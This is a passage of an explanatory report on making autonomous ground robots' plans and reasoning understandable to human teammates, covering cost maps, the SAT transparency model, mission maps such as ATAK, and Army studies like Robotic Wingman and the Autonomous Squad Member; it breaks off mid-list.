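# Making autonomous ground robots' intent and decisions understandable to their human teammates

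## What people need to know about a robot teammate

A human-robot team is one or more people and one or more robots that share a task and depend on each other's actions. On land, the robot is usually an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a wheeled, tracked or legged machine that moves without a person aboard. Armies use UGVs to carry supplies, fetch the wounded and look for explosives, and rescue services send them into places too dangerous for people. Some UGVs are steered by a remote driver, while others choose their own path and sometimes their own next action. People who work beside a robot that makes these choices have to judge what it has detected, what it will do next and why, in time to stop it when it is wrong and without interrupting it when it is right.

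### Ground robots in late 2026

The war in Ukraine has turned UGVs from an experiment into routine equipment. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Most are supply runs. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade involve logistics or evacuation. It also describes a rescue near Pokrovsk in March 2026, when a robot travelled about 12 km each way over 12 hours to collect a casualty. A drone hit the robot, which briefly lost communications, but the wounded soldier survived.

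People steer many of these machines remotely. Reuters reporters who visited one unit for The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* found the operators in a command centre, holding controllers in front of a black-and-white video feed. Operators like these know the vehicle's next turn because they choose it, but the soldiers waiting at the other end may still have to guess. The weak point of remote control is its dependence on a radio or satellite link. Full autonomy would remove that dependence, but Noone (2026) reports in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* that even robots with the latest machine vision struggle on the churned-up ground between the lines.

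Some ground robots are starting to drive themselves. In November 2026 a Ukrainian robot covered almost 20 km with no one steering, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. People had already decided where it would go, and troops had scanned the route. The software did the driving while the crew watched for mines and drones. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* contrasts American programmes' emphasis on autonomy with Ukraine's cheaper and often remotely controlled vehicles. In June 2026 the Marine Corps awarded its first production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles, worth $20 million (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). Armed UGVs also fall under rules on human control of weapons, but an unarmed supply robot already raises most of the questions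 about how people understand a robot teammate.

### How a ground robot decides

In a hypothetical example, a squad of six soldiers has one four-wheeled robot that carries their water, batteries and a stretcher. The squad leader uses a map on a tablet to send the robot to a farmhouse 900 metres away, across a ploughed field. A track runs round the field beside a wood.

The robot collects data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors. Software turns this data into estimates, for example that a shape ahead is a fence or that the robot is within two metres of a given point. A display could show the leader the objects detected, the software's confidence level for each, and the areas outside the sensors' view.

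Next the software builds a cost map, which gives each patch of ground a number for how hard it is to cross. *DGT-Map* (2026) defines the expected cost of crossing point (x, y) on heading θ in vehicle v as a function c(x, y, θ, v) with values from 0 to 1. Heading matters because a robot may roll easily down a bank that it could not climb, and the vehicle matters because a ditch that traps a small machine may barely slow a large one.

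These numbers can come from a complicated process. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on satellite images, aerial lidar scans, public map data and 1,130 km of GPS tracks from human drivers. The network outputs traversability, which is high where cost is low, so values near 1 mean easy ground. The drivers' tracks have the most influence in training, while slope, sudden changes in height and the strength of the laser's reflection have smaller effects. The slope term, for example, pulls a patch's value towards exp(−s²/2σ²), where s is the slope in radians and σ is 0.445. This gives about 0.93 for a slope of 10 degrees, 0.50 for 30 degrees and 0.21 for 45. Training treats ground that no driver crossed as unknown, not as impassable, but the finished map still gives it a value.

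A patch of colour on a cost map may not show whether it represents a steep slope or thick vegetation, or whether the cost estimate is based on a hundred tracks or none. An interface could name the feature that gave the patch its high cost and mark the places where the estimate is based on few or no tracks.

A planner then looks for the route with the lowest total cost. Suppose the straight line across the field is 900 metres at a cost of 0.7 per metre, which makes 630, and the track by the wood is 1,400 metres at 0.3 per metre, which makes 420. The robot takes the track, and a soldier watching from behind sees it turn away from the farmhouse for no apparent reason. It would help the soldier to know the chosen route, the rejected route and the difference in cost between them.

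Many robots have two planners, a long-range one for the whole journey and a short-range one that reacts to what the sensors detect nearby. Viswanath and colleagues compared using both planners with using the short-range planner alone, on seven routes at two sites. With both, the lengths of the robot's paths came within 5.5% of a human driver's, compared with 13.9% for the short-range planner alone, and operators had to intervene about 85% less often. However, a display that draws the robot's path from the long-range plan may be correct about the next kilometre but wrong about the next ten metres, because the short-range planner can depart from that plan.

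Finally, there are rules for when to stop or ask for help. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues propose one in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026). The robot predicts a deliberately pessimistic safety margin for each possible action, such as how far the force of a contact would stay below the permitted limit. If the designers set the tolerance at 5%, the real margin should be worse than predicted in no more than 5% of validation trials. The robot acts only if the predicted margin is above zero, and otherwise falls back on a defined safe behaviour. They also want the robot to yield or ask for clarification when its motion leaves people in doubt.

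Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. These look alike from the outside. The squad leader needs to know which it is and, if the robot is waiting for an answer, what the question is.

### Transparency and legibility

A robot's intent is its current goal and the actions it plans to take next. People can learn it from an interface or from the robot's behaviour, and researchers have a separate term for each.

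Transparency belongs to the interface. The standard definition comes from a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*: how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. ("Agent" here covers robots as well as planning software.)

Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from what it does or signals. Robot-motion researchers measure it as the probability an observer would assign to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement, with the most weight on the early moments. Legibility is easily confused with predictability, which is how well a movement matches what people expect when they already know the goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of two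 targets side by side. A straight path to one is efficient and predictable, but at first an observer can't tell which target the robot is heading for. Curving early towards the intended target makes the path longer but more legible.

A robot can be legible or transparent without being both. If the squad's robot swings clearly towards the track, a soldier with no screen can see where it is going, but not that the field was too soft or that the battery is low. A good tablet display could show both facts, but a soldier lying in a ditch with a rifle in both hands couldn't use it. Transparency covers more, since it includes reasons and expected results, but legibility reaches people who have no display or no time to look at one.

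### Situation awareness and the SAT levels

Military researchers most often base what the interface should contain on situation awareness (SA), which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues adopted these levels in their 2014 Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) phrases the model's levels as questions: what is the agent trying to achieve, why is it doing that, and what should the operator expect to happen?

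Here are both sets of levels for the squad's robot, which has stopped at the edge of the field.

| Level | Situation awareness: what the squad leader grasps | SAT: what the interface supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception: the robot is at the edge of the field and is not moving | Current state and plan: stopped; next, take the track by the wood to the farmhouse |
| 2 | Comprehension: the field is too soft for a loaded vehicle | Reasoning: soft ground ahead; the track is longer but costs less |
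| 3 | Projection: the water will arrive after dark, so the squad should ration it | Projected result and uncertainty: arrival in 40 minutes, give or take 15; enough battery for one way |

The middle column describes a person's mental state, while the right-hand column describes information on a screen, which an interface can display even if the leader never looks at it. Endsley's levels of awareness also build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues treat the SAT levels as separate kinds of information that a designer can choose from. They suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome (levels 1 and 3), not the reasons.

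In this first version, information flows only from the robot to the person. A later paper by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, reviews three research programmes, including the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule for an infantry squad, and concludes that the person must also be able to tell the robot things. People often have facts that the robot lacks, such as intelligence reports. If the robot displays the constraints behind its plan, someone can notice that one of them no longer matters and tell the robot to drop it. Suppose the squad's robot avoids a footbridge that its map lists as destroyed, but the leader knows that engineers repaired it yesterday. Level 1 alone would show the leader a strange detour, while level 2 would show the mistaken reason for it, which the leader could correct,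 given a way to do so, so that the robot can plan again.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe that replanning as a loop. A new goal changes which constraints matter, which changes the predicted result. If the actual result doesn't match the prediction, the robot chooses another plan. In their example, a vehicle on its way to a sign gets stuck in a mud puddle, detects the mismatch and switches to the goal of getting out. The person can intervene in the goal, the reasoning or the forecast at any point, and the robot needs some model of the person's intent and duties. This was a design proposal in 2018. The paper's experiments tested information flowing from agent to human and left the two-way controls for later studies.

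### How studies measure understanding

To find out whether a display improves awareness, researchers often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They run a mission in simulation, freeze it without warning, blank the screens and ask factual questions, such as where the robot is, why it stopped and which way it will turn next. They then score the answers against what the simulator recorded, so the method measures what people know rather than what they believe they know. Because SAGAT interrupts the mission, it suits a simulator much better than a live mission.

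Studies also measure performance, because knowledge is useful only if people act on it. In a takeover task, the robot makes an error and researchers record whether the person steps in, how long that takes, and how often people step in when nothing is wrong. In detection tasks, researchers count the threats or robot faults that participants notice, often while the participants also do another job, as a soldier would. A count of interventions alone is harder to interpret. The 85% drop that Viswanath and colleagues report indicates that the robot drove better, but the same drop in a test of a new display might mean that people had stopped checking.

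Workload needs its own measure because reading extra information takes effort, and Chen and colleagues expected transparent displays to add this effort. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes after weighting them by how much each mattered to the task. A low score is a good result only if performance holds up, since people who have stopped monitoring the robot will also report low workload.

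Trust scales are also questionnaires. Participants rate how far they agree that, for example, the system is reliable or they are wary of it. Researchers can infer trust from behaviour as well, and Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting on the robot's cue, as when a driver takes the detour it recommends, while reliance means taking no precautions as long as the robot raises no alarm.

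Outside the laboratory, teams learn from a mission through an after-action review (AAR), a structured discussion of what they planned, what happened and why.

### Why more trust is not the aim

Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot in a given setting. The goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the robot's actual reliability. Too much trust leads people to misuse the robot and let its errors pass, while too little leads to disuse and to people overriding the robot when it is right.

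Suppose the robot recommends 100 routes, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. A crew that accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions. A more cautious crew that accepts 72 of the good routes and rejects 15 of the bad ones makes 87. The first crew would probably score higher on a trust scale, but it would send the robot down 20 bad routes, compared with five for the second crew.

A good display should therefore sometimes lower trust. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because people ought to trust a robot less if the added information shows that it is unreliable. According to Chen's 2021 summary of the research, however, reported trust does tend to rise as displays reveal more. It also cites a study in which projections of future results may have led people to over-trust an unreliable agent.

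People can perform best with the version of an agent they trust least, as in an experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review. Participants guided a simulated convoy with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes. One version gave only the recommendation, another added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third added both the reason and the age of the information behind it. Participants who got the reason alone chose the best routes and were least inclined to accept the agent's advice uncritically. They also reported less trust in the agent than the other two groups did, so judging the versions by trust ratings alone would have put the most effective one last.

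## What mission maps show and what they leave out

Crews that work with robots often follow them on a mission map, a top-down display of the whole team's positions, routes and tasks. US forces in the field use one called the Android Team Awareness Kit (ATAK), an app for ordinary phones and tablets. *Improving Situation Awareness with the Android Team Awareness Kit (ATAK)* (Usbeck, Gillen and colleagues, 2015) says the app is meant to help small units know where they are, where the rest of the team is and how to communicate with them. A map like this can show most of SAT level 1, the robot's current state and plan, and lets people estimate when the robot will arrive. It seldom shows the robot's reasons, which belong to level 2.

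### From robot to icon

ATAK starts with a base map, such as a road map or a satellite photograph, and draws other information over it. The layers go out of date at different rates. Ground height hardly changes, and imagery changes when an aircraft or satellite photographs the area again. The positions of people and vehicles change constantly, so each device keeps sending its position to the others over whatever network the team has.

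These reports commonly use a format called Cursor on Target. According to a developers' page, *message format*, each message contains an identifier, a type code, the time of the report, the time when the report goes stale, the coordinates and height, two figures for the possible error in position, and an optional details section. The receiving tablet uses the type code to choose a symbol, such as the one for a friendly ground vehicle, and draws it at the coordinates.

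Some information can be lost at this step. The map may show the same sharp icon for a robot whose position is known to within 2 metres and one whose position is uncertain by 40 metres. If the radio link fails, the icon stays at the last reported position, so a stopped robot and a robot that has lost its link can look alike until the report goes stale.

The robot produces far more information than it sends. Suppose the squad's robot sends a 500-byte message every five seconds, an average of 100 bytes per second. A lidar that records 300,000 points per second at 12 bytes each produces 3.6 million bytes per second, and the cameras, the cost map and the routes that the planner rejected add to that total.

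The map simplifies routes and tasks in a similar way. A route in ATAK is an ordered set of points, which the user can label for walking, driving or flying. The line between two points shows the plan, while the robot's short-range planner decides how to get round each ditch and bush. Tasks appear as standard military symbols, such as a phase line, which a unit uses to time its advance, often by stopping there to report before going on. Users can also mark an event with a point on the map and attach a photograph or file to it.

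### What a shared map does well

Teams without such a map have to get the same information by talking. According to the Center of Excellence for Advanced Technology Aerial Firefighting's *Introduction to the Team Awareness Kit*, emergency crews on foot typically rely on voice radio and perhaps a rarely updated topographic map. Schmidt writes in *ATAK* that written plans for wildfires typically change once every 24 hours. Fire managers track every aircraft, but firefighters on the ground rarely, if ever, have automatic position tracking.

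Armies also want mission maps because they can improve coordination and reduce the risk that soldiers fire on their own side. Usbeck and colleagues credit an earlier system, Blue Force Tracker, with both benefits. Vehicles and soldiers using it broadcast their positions. Showing a supply robot on the same map helps its squad in similar ways. Soldiers can meet it at the right place, and a neighbouring unit that hears an engine in the trees can check whose it is.

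Air Force Materiel Command points out that the messages are also small enough to relay where bandwidth is limited, as it often is for troops who depend on satellite links and handheld radios. Human attention is limited too. Lane and Rexwinkle (2023), in *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, warn that teams of people and autonomous systems can produce huge amounts of data too complex for anyone to act on, and that future tools must reduce it. They expect this need to grow as crews shrink. An Abrams tank has a crew of four, while the Army's planned mix of crewed and robotic vehicles would average fewer than one soldier per vehicle.

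A commander with several vehicles and a weak radio link therefore has good reasons to prefer icons to video. But the icons leave out whatever the messages don't carry. Jacoby, Bonanno and colleagues' *After Action Report*, a summary of a 2014 meeting of Cursor on Target users, describes the messages' content as "What, When, Where" information. That list doesn't include "why", but the message format is extensible, so a robot's software could put a reason in the details section if its designers chose to send one and the map's designers chose to display it.

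### One detour, four causes

The missing reason matters when the robot takes a detour. Suppose the leader sends the squad's robot down a road to a supply point. Partway along, the icon leaves the road, travels 1,100 metres round a wood and rejoins the road only 300 metres further on. At one metre per second, the extra 800 metres would take a little over 13 minutes. At least four events could produce that line on the map.

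| What happened | What the leader should do | Which records identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A fallen tree blocked the road | Let the robot continue, and mark the road as blocked for other vehicles | The planner's log shows the cost of the road rising just before the turn; the camera image shows a tree |
| The robot classed a shallow puddle as deep water | Send it through once someone has confirmed the depth, and report the mistake to the developers | The planner's log shows the same rise in cost; the image shows a puddle, perhaps with fresh tyre tracks through it |
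| False satellite signals moved the icon while the robot stayed on the road | Find out where the robot is before anyone goes to meet it or fires nearby | The satellite position disagrees with the wheel sensors and lidar; the camera shows road throughout |
| Headquarters told the robot to drop off batteries with another squad | Call headquarters before overriding the order | The command log shows a new destination, who sent it and when |

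If the leader wrongly assumes that the robot has mistaken a puddle for deep water and orders it through, the squad may lose the robot. If the leader assumes that the robot is avoiding an obstacle when the map is showing it in the wrong place, soldiers may walk round the wood to meet it and not find it there.

The command log is enough to identify the new order. The times of the reports would help identify the position error. The icon would cover 1,100 metres while the robot drove 300, so it would appear to move at about 3.7 metres per second while the wheels recorded one.

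The tree and the puddle are harder to tell apart because the robot's software concluded in both cases that the road was impassable. A log of the robot's decisions would contain that conclusion whether it was right or wrong. To check it, someone has to see what the robot saw when it decided to turn. A still photograph could be enough, without streaming video. One compressed photograph of 50 kilobytes contains as much data as about eight minutes of the position reports in the earlier example, and ATAK users can already attach photographs to points on the map.

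### What the Robotic Wingman crews found

Soldiers have encountered this problem in practice. The US Army's Robotic Wingman programme paired a crewed command vehicle with an armed robotic one, both converted Humvees. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes the first Soldier and Marine crews to operate the system, during a week of gunnery exercises in October 2018. Each crew had four service members and an engineer who drove the command vehicle.

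The commander, the robot's operator and its gunner each had a touchscreen. The map screen combined an aerial image with military symbols, movement plans, grid lines and the area each sensor covered. Another screen showed live video, and urgent alerts appeared at the top.

At one point the icon of the crew's own command vehicle stopped moving on the map. The report gives three possible causes, each of which would need a different repair: the autonomy software was not working, the vehicle had lost communications, or it had a localisation fault, meaning it had lost track of its position. Operators also found that waypoints, the points that mark out a route, appeared in the wrong place by varying amounts. Schaefer and colleagues concluded that the map needed more accurate information about the vehicle's position. When the radio link failed, the display showed the failure but not what the crew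 should do about it. Several crew members said losing the connection had damaged their trust in the system.

The crews reported no information overload and asked for more on their maps, including contour lines, a distance scale and the range within which the two vehicles could communicate. They also wanted a switch to hide the range fans, shaded areas that showed the reach of sensors and weapons, because the fans sometimes covered the map. Adding the robot's reasons to the same screen would also take up some of its limited space.

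The gunnery scores reveal little about what caused them. Each run had seven engagements worth up to 100 points each. On the last day, the Soldiers scored 677 in a run without ammunition and 563 with live ammunition, while the Marines scored 579 and 327. The crews' skill or nerves may explain part of the drop, but there were also faults during that day's live runs. The weapon's aim jumped upwards as a gunner was pulling the trigger, a sensor screen froze, and one gunner had no control of the weapon before the run began. A score sheet alone would not show how many points the crews lost to each problem. The researchers' list of faults also sometimes gives a symptom without its cause. One entry from the previous day, for example, records only that the robot was moving unusually slowly between positions.

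Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) recorded more in a later simulator study with 28 cadets, described in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. They used a version of the same interface that stored every button press and its time, and they also recorded how often the cadets intervened and how long they relied on the vehicle. In the detour example, records like these could show that a person had changed the route, but not whether the obstacle was a tree or a puddle.

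Good results did not depend on crews trusting the robots. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied a larger experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Three of its four robotic-vehicle crews scored at least 600 out of 700 in live-fire gunnery, while the least experienced crew scored 299. The soldiers still did many tasks by hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators who drove the robots gave them an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness, and the gunners gave them 3.50. The gunners rated the robots' autonomous capability at only 2.00, although they had not used the self-driving functions themselves. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners' opinion.

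Based on the soldiers' reviews, the study attributes the low trust to unfamiliar equipment, worries about safety and reliability, and a possible lack of transparency when systems failed. It could not separate the effects of these factors. Much of the equipment was still in development, so the soldiers may have been right to be cautious.

### Reviewing a mission from above

Reviews after a mission could answer some questions that a crew has no time to ask during it. They are harder to run with a robot on the team, because the robot usually can't explain a detour to the group as a soldier can. *Visualizing Human-Autonomy Team Dynamics Through the Development of a Global After-Action Review* (Taberski, Davis and colleagues, 2021) presents the Global After-Action Review Technology (GAART), a tool that Army researchers developed for these reviews as part of the Wingman line of research. Brewer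 and colleagues write that its developers made it specifically for gunnery teams that combine crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and they planned to use it in later experiments.

GAART lets soldiers review a mission from a bird's-eye view. Map overlays show which technology the crew used, which paths they planned and how the vehicles moved, alongside statistics. For the squad's detour, soldiers could compare the planned road with the actual route around the wood and find the minute when the two diverged. If the record of technology use showed that an operator had taken over the controls at that minute, that would explain the detour.

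A mission map may not explain a robot's actions if the robot was driving itself. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the high-level views in recent review tools, including GAART, may miss details of how robots behave and make decisions. This limits how well a team can analyse what a robot did and intended. They propose a replay that marks hazards and the robot's mode on the recorded scene.

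This argument is based on the design of the tools. Dallas and colleagues compared their own replay with a screen recording and a spoken review, and none of their participants used GAART, so their results can't show how much people miss when they review a mission from above. The detour example supports the argument when the cause lies in the robot's perception, because a map of movements doesn't distinguish the tree from the puddle. It gives less support when the cause is an order or a takeover, which a bird's-eye view could show if the tool displayed the relevant log. A direct test would give reviewers recorded detours with known causes and count how many causes they identified with each tool.

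Army researchers have since moved towards combining the two kinds of record. Mobility Engineering Tech's *How the US Army is Advancing Research in Robotics, AI and Autonomy* describes tools meant to let soldiers find out when an autonomous system deviated and why. The software aligns data streams in time, including video and the robot's position and navigation data. Soldiers can use a camera image to explain a turn only if it was taken just before the turn. If the camera and navigation clocks differ by 20 seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second will appear to have reacted to something 20 metres away from the real cause.

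Another approach is to add the team's shared goals, and the risks to them, to the map itself. *Navigating Team Cognition* proposes a display called Goal Terrain that would do this, so that people and machines could see how each update relates to those goals. Its designers predict that this would shorten communication and make intentions clearer.

### The West Point pilot study

*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, presented by Aldridge, Errico and colleagues in May 2025, describes a small pilot experiment in which operators planned a robot mission on a military map. The researchers are developing a set of tools called Planning Execution to After-Action Review (PETAAR), which is meant to turn a commander's map sketch directly into instructions that robots can carry out. An expert programmer currently has to translate the sketch, which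 can take minutes to hours. The researchers covered planning and execution in the pilot and left the review tools for later.

The 22 participants were cadets, staff and faculty at the US Military Academy. Each moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three phase lines to radio for permission to continue. Everyone did this twice, once in each of two conditions, and the order varied. In the individual condition, they used a monitoring program called pMarineViewer to place a waypoint for each robot at each phase line, 12 in all. In the group condition, they used ATAK to place one waypoint per phase line, three in all, and the robots kept the formation themselves.

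| Average result | Individual waypoints | One waypoint for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (correct answers) | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Formation score (out of 12) | 9.45 | 12 |
| Time to complete the mission | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 68.9 | 69.4 |

The differences in situation awareness and formation were statistically significant, and the other three were not. The formation result is weak evidence about the operators, because the software guaranteed a perfect score in the group condition. When people placed the waypoints themselves, only six of the 22 kept a perfect wedge throughout, and four had robots collide.

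The gain in situation awareness is harder to explain because the planning tool and the robots' autonomy changed together. ATAK may have given participants a clearer picture of the mission, or they may have had more attention to spare because they had three waypoints to place and no formation to maintain. The second explanation fits the fact that participants in both conditions watched the robots on the same display, pMarineViewer, during the run. The researchers would have needed another condition, such as group control from within pMarineViewer, to separate the two causes.

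The gain was also small. The researchers asked a question roughly every 30 seconds, or about eight in a four-minute mission, so a difference of about five percentage points is less than half a question per person. They had calculated that they needed 36 participants but used fewer because this was a pilot. Workload was so low in both conditions that an easier method could not have reduced it much. Aldridge and colleagues expect a more complex mission to produce larger differences.

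The study's questions limit what it can reveal about transparency. The researchers used a variation on SAGAT, asking yes-or-no questions aloud while the mission continued and the map stayed visible. Participants could therefore look for the answer on the screen, and a guess had an even chance of being right. The published examples are whether there was a body of water on the map, whether the team had five robots and whether the robots could crash into each other. These are about the scene and the team, not about why a robot moved as it did. The robots also had few decisions to explain, because they drove a straight course over flat ground.

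## Status displays carried by a squad member

A mission map covers a whole team, so it shows little more than an icon for each robot. A soldier who walks beside one robot can carry a smaller second screen for that robot alone. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes an imagined scenario in which a soldier has such a screen mounted on their body armour. The screen flashes and shows that mortars have recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge protects another path. The soldier signals the squad to take the protected path.

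A soldier on patrol can only glance at a handheld or worn screen, so the display relies on state indicators, which are colours, icons, lights, sounds or words that report a robot's current mode or condition. Each indicator reduces a lot of data to something a person can take in within a second or two, and can leave out what that person needs to know.

### How a reading becomes a colour

Designers first choose which of the robot's internal variables to show. Boyce and colleagues chose four resources: perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication. Most of what the software computed, such as the penalty for crossing each patch of ground, had no indicator.

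Each resource had three categories, with green meaning good condition or full strength, yellow average and red poor. Suppose yellow covers a battery charge from 30% to 70%, and the trip to the farmhouse uses 20% each way. A robot that leaves with 68% will return with 28%, while one that leaves with 32% will get there but not back. The squad leader deciding whether to send them sees the same yellow icon for both.

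A percentage beside the icon would solve this problem for the battery, but not for an indicator that combines several measurements. For example, a yellow mechanical icon might mean a hot motor or a cracked wheel. The leader should stop the robot to let a hot motor cool, but should unload a robot with a cracked wheel because the damage will get worse with every metre. Adding the word "motor" or "wheel" to the display would show which fault the robot has.

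Designers also have to decide when an indicator updates. It can refresh on a fixed schedule or only when a value crosses into another category. The second method requires fewer messages, but an icon may flicker if the value hovers near the boundary. Using two thresholds prevents this. For example, the communication icon could turn yellow when signal strength falls below 40% and return to green only when it rises above 50%. Like a mission map, the screen also needs a way to mark stale readings.

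People can miss an update even when the screen shows it. Participants in a study by Boyce and colleagues averaged 88% correct when asked which resources were currently green, but only 62% when asked how long ago a status icon had last changed. A small timer or a brief highlight on the changed icon might help.

Designers can show the software's uncertainty by fading or blurring an icon. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people judged whether an icon stood for something hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). Participants who saw only degraded icons identified them better than participants who also saw probabilities. A faded icon can therefore show how sure the software is without a number, though it doesn't show why the software is unsure.

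### The Autonomous Squad Member's display

Army researchers studied these choices with the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), a simulated robotic mule for an infantry squad. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes how the ASM carries supplies towards a rally point while balancing competing motivators, such as finishing the mission and keeping enough resources for later goals. Its software ranks these motivators using what it detects around it, the results of its past actions, its resource levels and what its human teammates seem to be doing. It then selects an action, such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts what resources that action will use.

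The researchers redesigned the display between their first two experiments. The later version has an "at a glance" panel with user-tested icons in the upper left corner. The rest of the screen includes a map and the robot's resource levels. The table matches the main elements to the SAT levels.

| Element | How the display shows it | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived surroundings | Icons on the map for events and hazards | 1 |
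| Perceived squad activity | An icon for what the robot has detected its teammates doing | 1 |
| Current action or goal | An icon in the "at a glance" panel | 1 |
| Resources | Indicators of current levels | 1 |
| Strongest motivator | One icon in the panel, for example for time or resources | 2 |
| Predicted result | An icon with one to three red squares for the expected loss; projected arrival time | 3 |
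| Uncertainty | Semi-opaque squares beside the prediction; rings of varying opacity around map icons | 3 |

Suppose the ASM reaches a fallen tree and starts to go round it. The panel shows the detour, an icon indicating that time is the strongest motivator, and a battery symbol with two squares. The solid red square marks a level of charge the robot will certainly lose, and the semi-opaque square marks a second level it may lose. On the map, a large faded ring round a hazard means that the robot has only an approximate location for it.

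The squad activity icon lets soldiers check whether the robot has correctly identified what they are doing. If they have stopped to drink and the icon shows them taking cover, they know that the robot has made a mistake and can expect its next action to be wrong too. They don't need to understand the robot's software to check this, because they only have to compare the icon with their own activity.

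The motivator icon leaves out more information, because it shows only the factor with the greatest weight. If the software gives time a weight of 51% and battery 49%, the icon shows time, just as it would if the weights were 95% and 5%. When the weights are that close, a slightly steeper slope could reverse the robot's choice, and the soldier would have no warning. Cha and colleagues make the related criticism that users can't see how the system prioritised its goals. They suggest letting users view the underlying logic on request, which would keep the default screen simple.

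### Forty-five students and three displays

The first experiment used the earlier display, on which the ASM appeared as a small vehicle icon moving along a set path. Boyce and colleagues recruited 48 college students and analysed complete data from 45, with an average age of 21. They randomly assigned 15 to each of three groups. Group 1 saw only the four coloured resource icons. Group 2 also saw the reasons for changes in the robot's resources, shown as map zones that could help or harm it, such as areas of rough ground, radio jamming or possible shelling. Group 3 saw everything Group 2 saw, plus a second set of icons for the robot's projected resources and faded symbols where information was uncertain.

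After about 45 minutes of training, participants watched six scenarios with ten waypoints each and answered eight questions about the robot, each asked 18 times in all.

| Average result | Group 1: status | Group 2: status and reasons | Group 3: status, reasons, projections and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four awareness questions compared across all groups | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 30.8% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
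| Change in trust in automation (maximum score 77) | −1.9 | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

The study found little evidence of a difference in situation awareness between the groups. A combined test of the four questions was significant (F(8,78) = 2.603, p = 0.014), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference on any single question. A comparison of only groups 2 and 3, on six questions, also found no significant difference (p = 0.978).

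That comparison excludes the "why" question, where the gap was large. Group 1's display didn't show the zones, so that group's correct answer would have been "I don't know". The researchers considered this unfair and removed the question for all three groups. This was reasonable, but it left out the question closest to SAT level 2. Still, the scores of groups 2 and 3 on that question show that most people could read a reason from the map when it was there.

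Trust in automation in general, measured with statements such as "Automated systems are reliable," rose only in group 2. The difference between the three groups' changes in trust was just significant (F(2,42) = 3.344, p = 0.045), but comparisons between individual groups were not. A separate questionnaire about trust in the robot itself showed no such effect (p = 0.677). Cha and colleagues later summarised the experiment as finding higher trust in the ASM in group 2 than in the other groups, which is a stronger conclusion than these tests support.

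Workload and usability did not differ significantly between groups, but the groups differed in which parts of the display they said they had used or found useful. In group 2, 11 of the 15 participants named the zones. In group 3, which had the same zones, only three did, while 12 named the current status icons. Nobody in group 3 named the projected status icons or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues concluded that people given the most information had fallen back on the simplest part of it.

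The projected icons may also have been ambiguous. Boyce and colleagues say they showed how much of each resource the robot would have left at the end of the scenario, whereas Cha and colleagues say they showed how much it would lose. If the battery was nearly empty but projected to lose no more charge, its icon would be red under the first description and green under the second. A participant unsure which description applied had good reason to look at the current status instead.

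### Sixty participants and four displays

Cha and colleagues explain that the first experiment had introduced projections and uncertainty together, so nobody could separate their effects. The second experiment split them. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 participants monitor the ASM and look for threats in a virtual environment at the same time. Each person used four versions of the redesigned display, in an order that varied between people:

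- status only (SAT level 1)
- status and the strongest motivator (levels 1 and 2)
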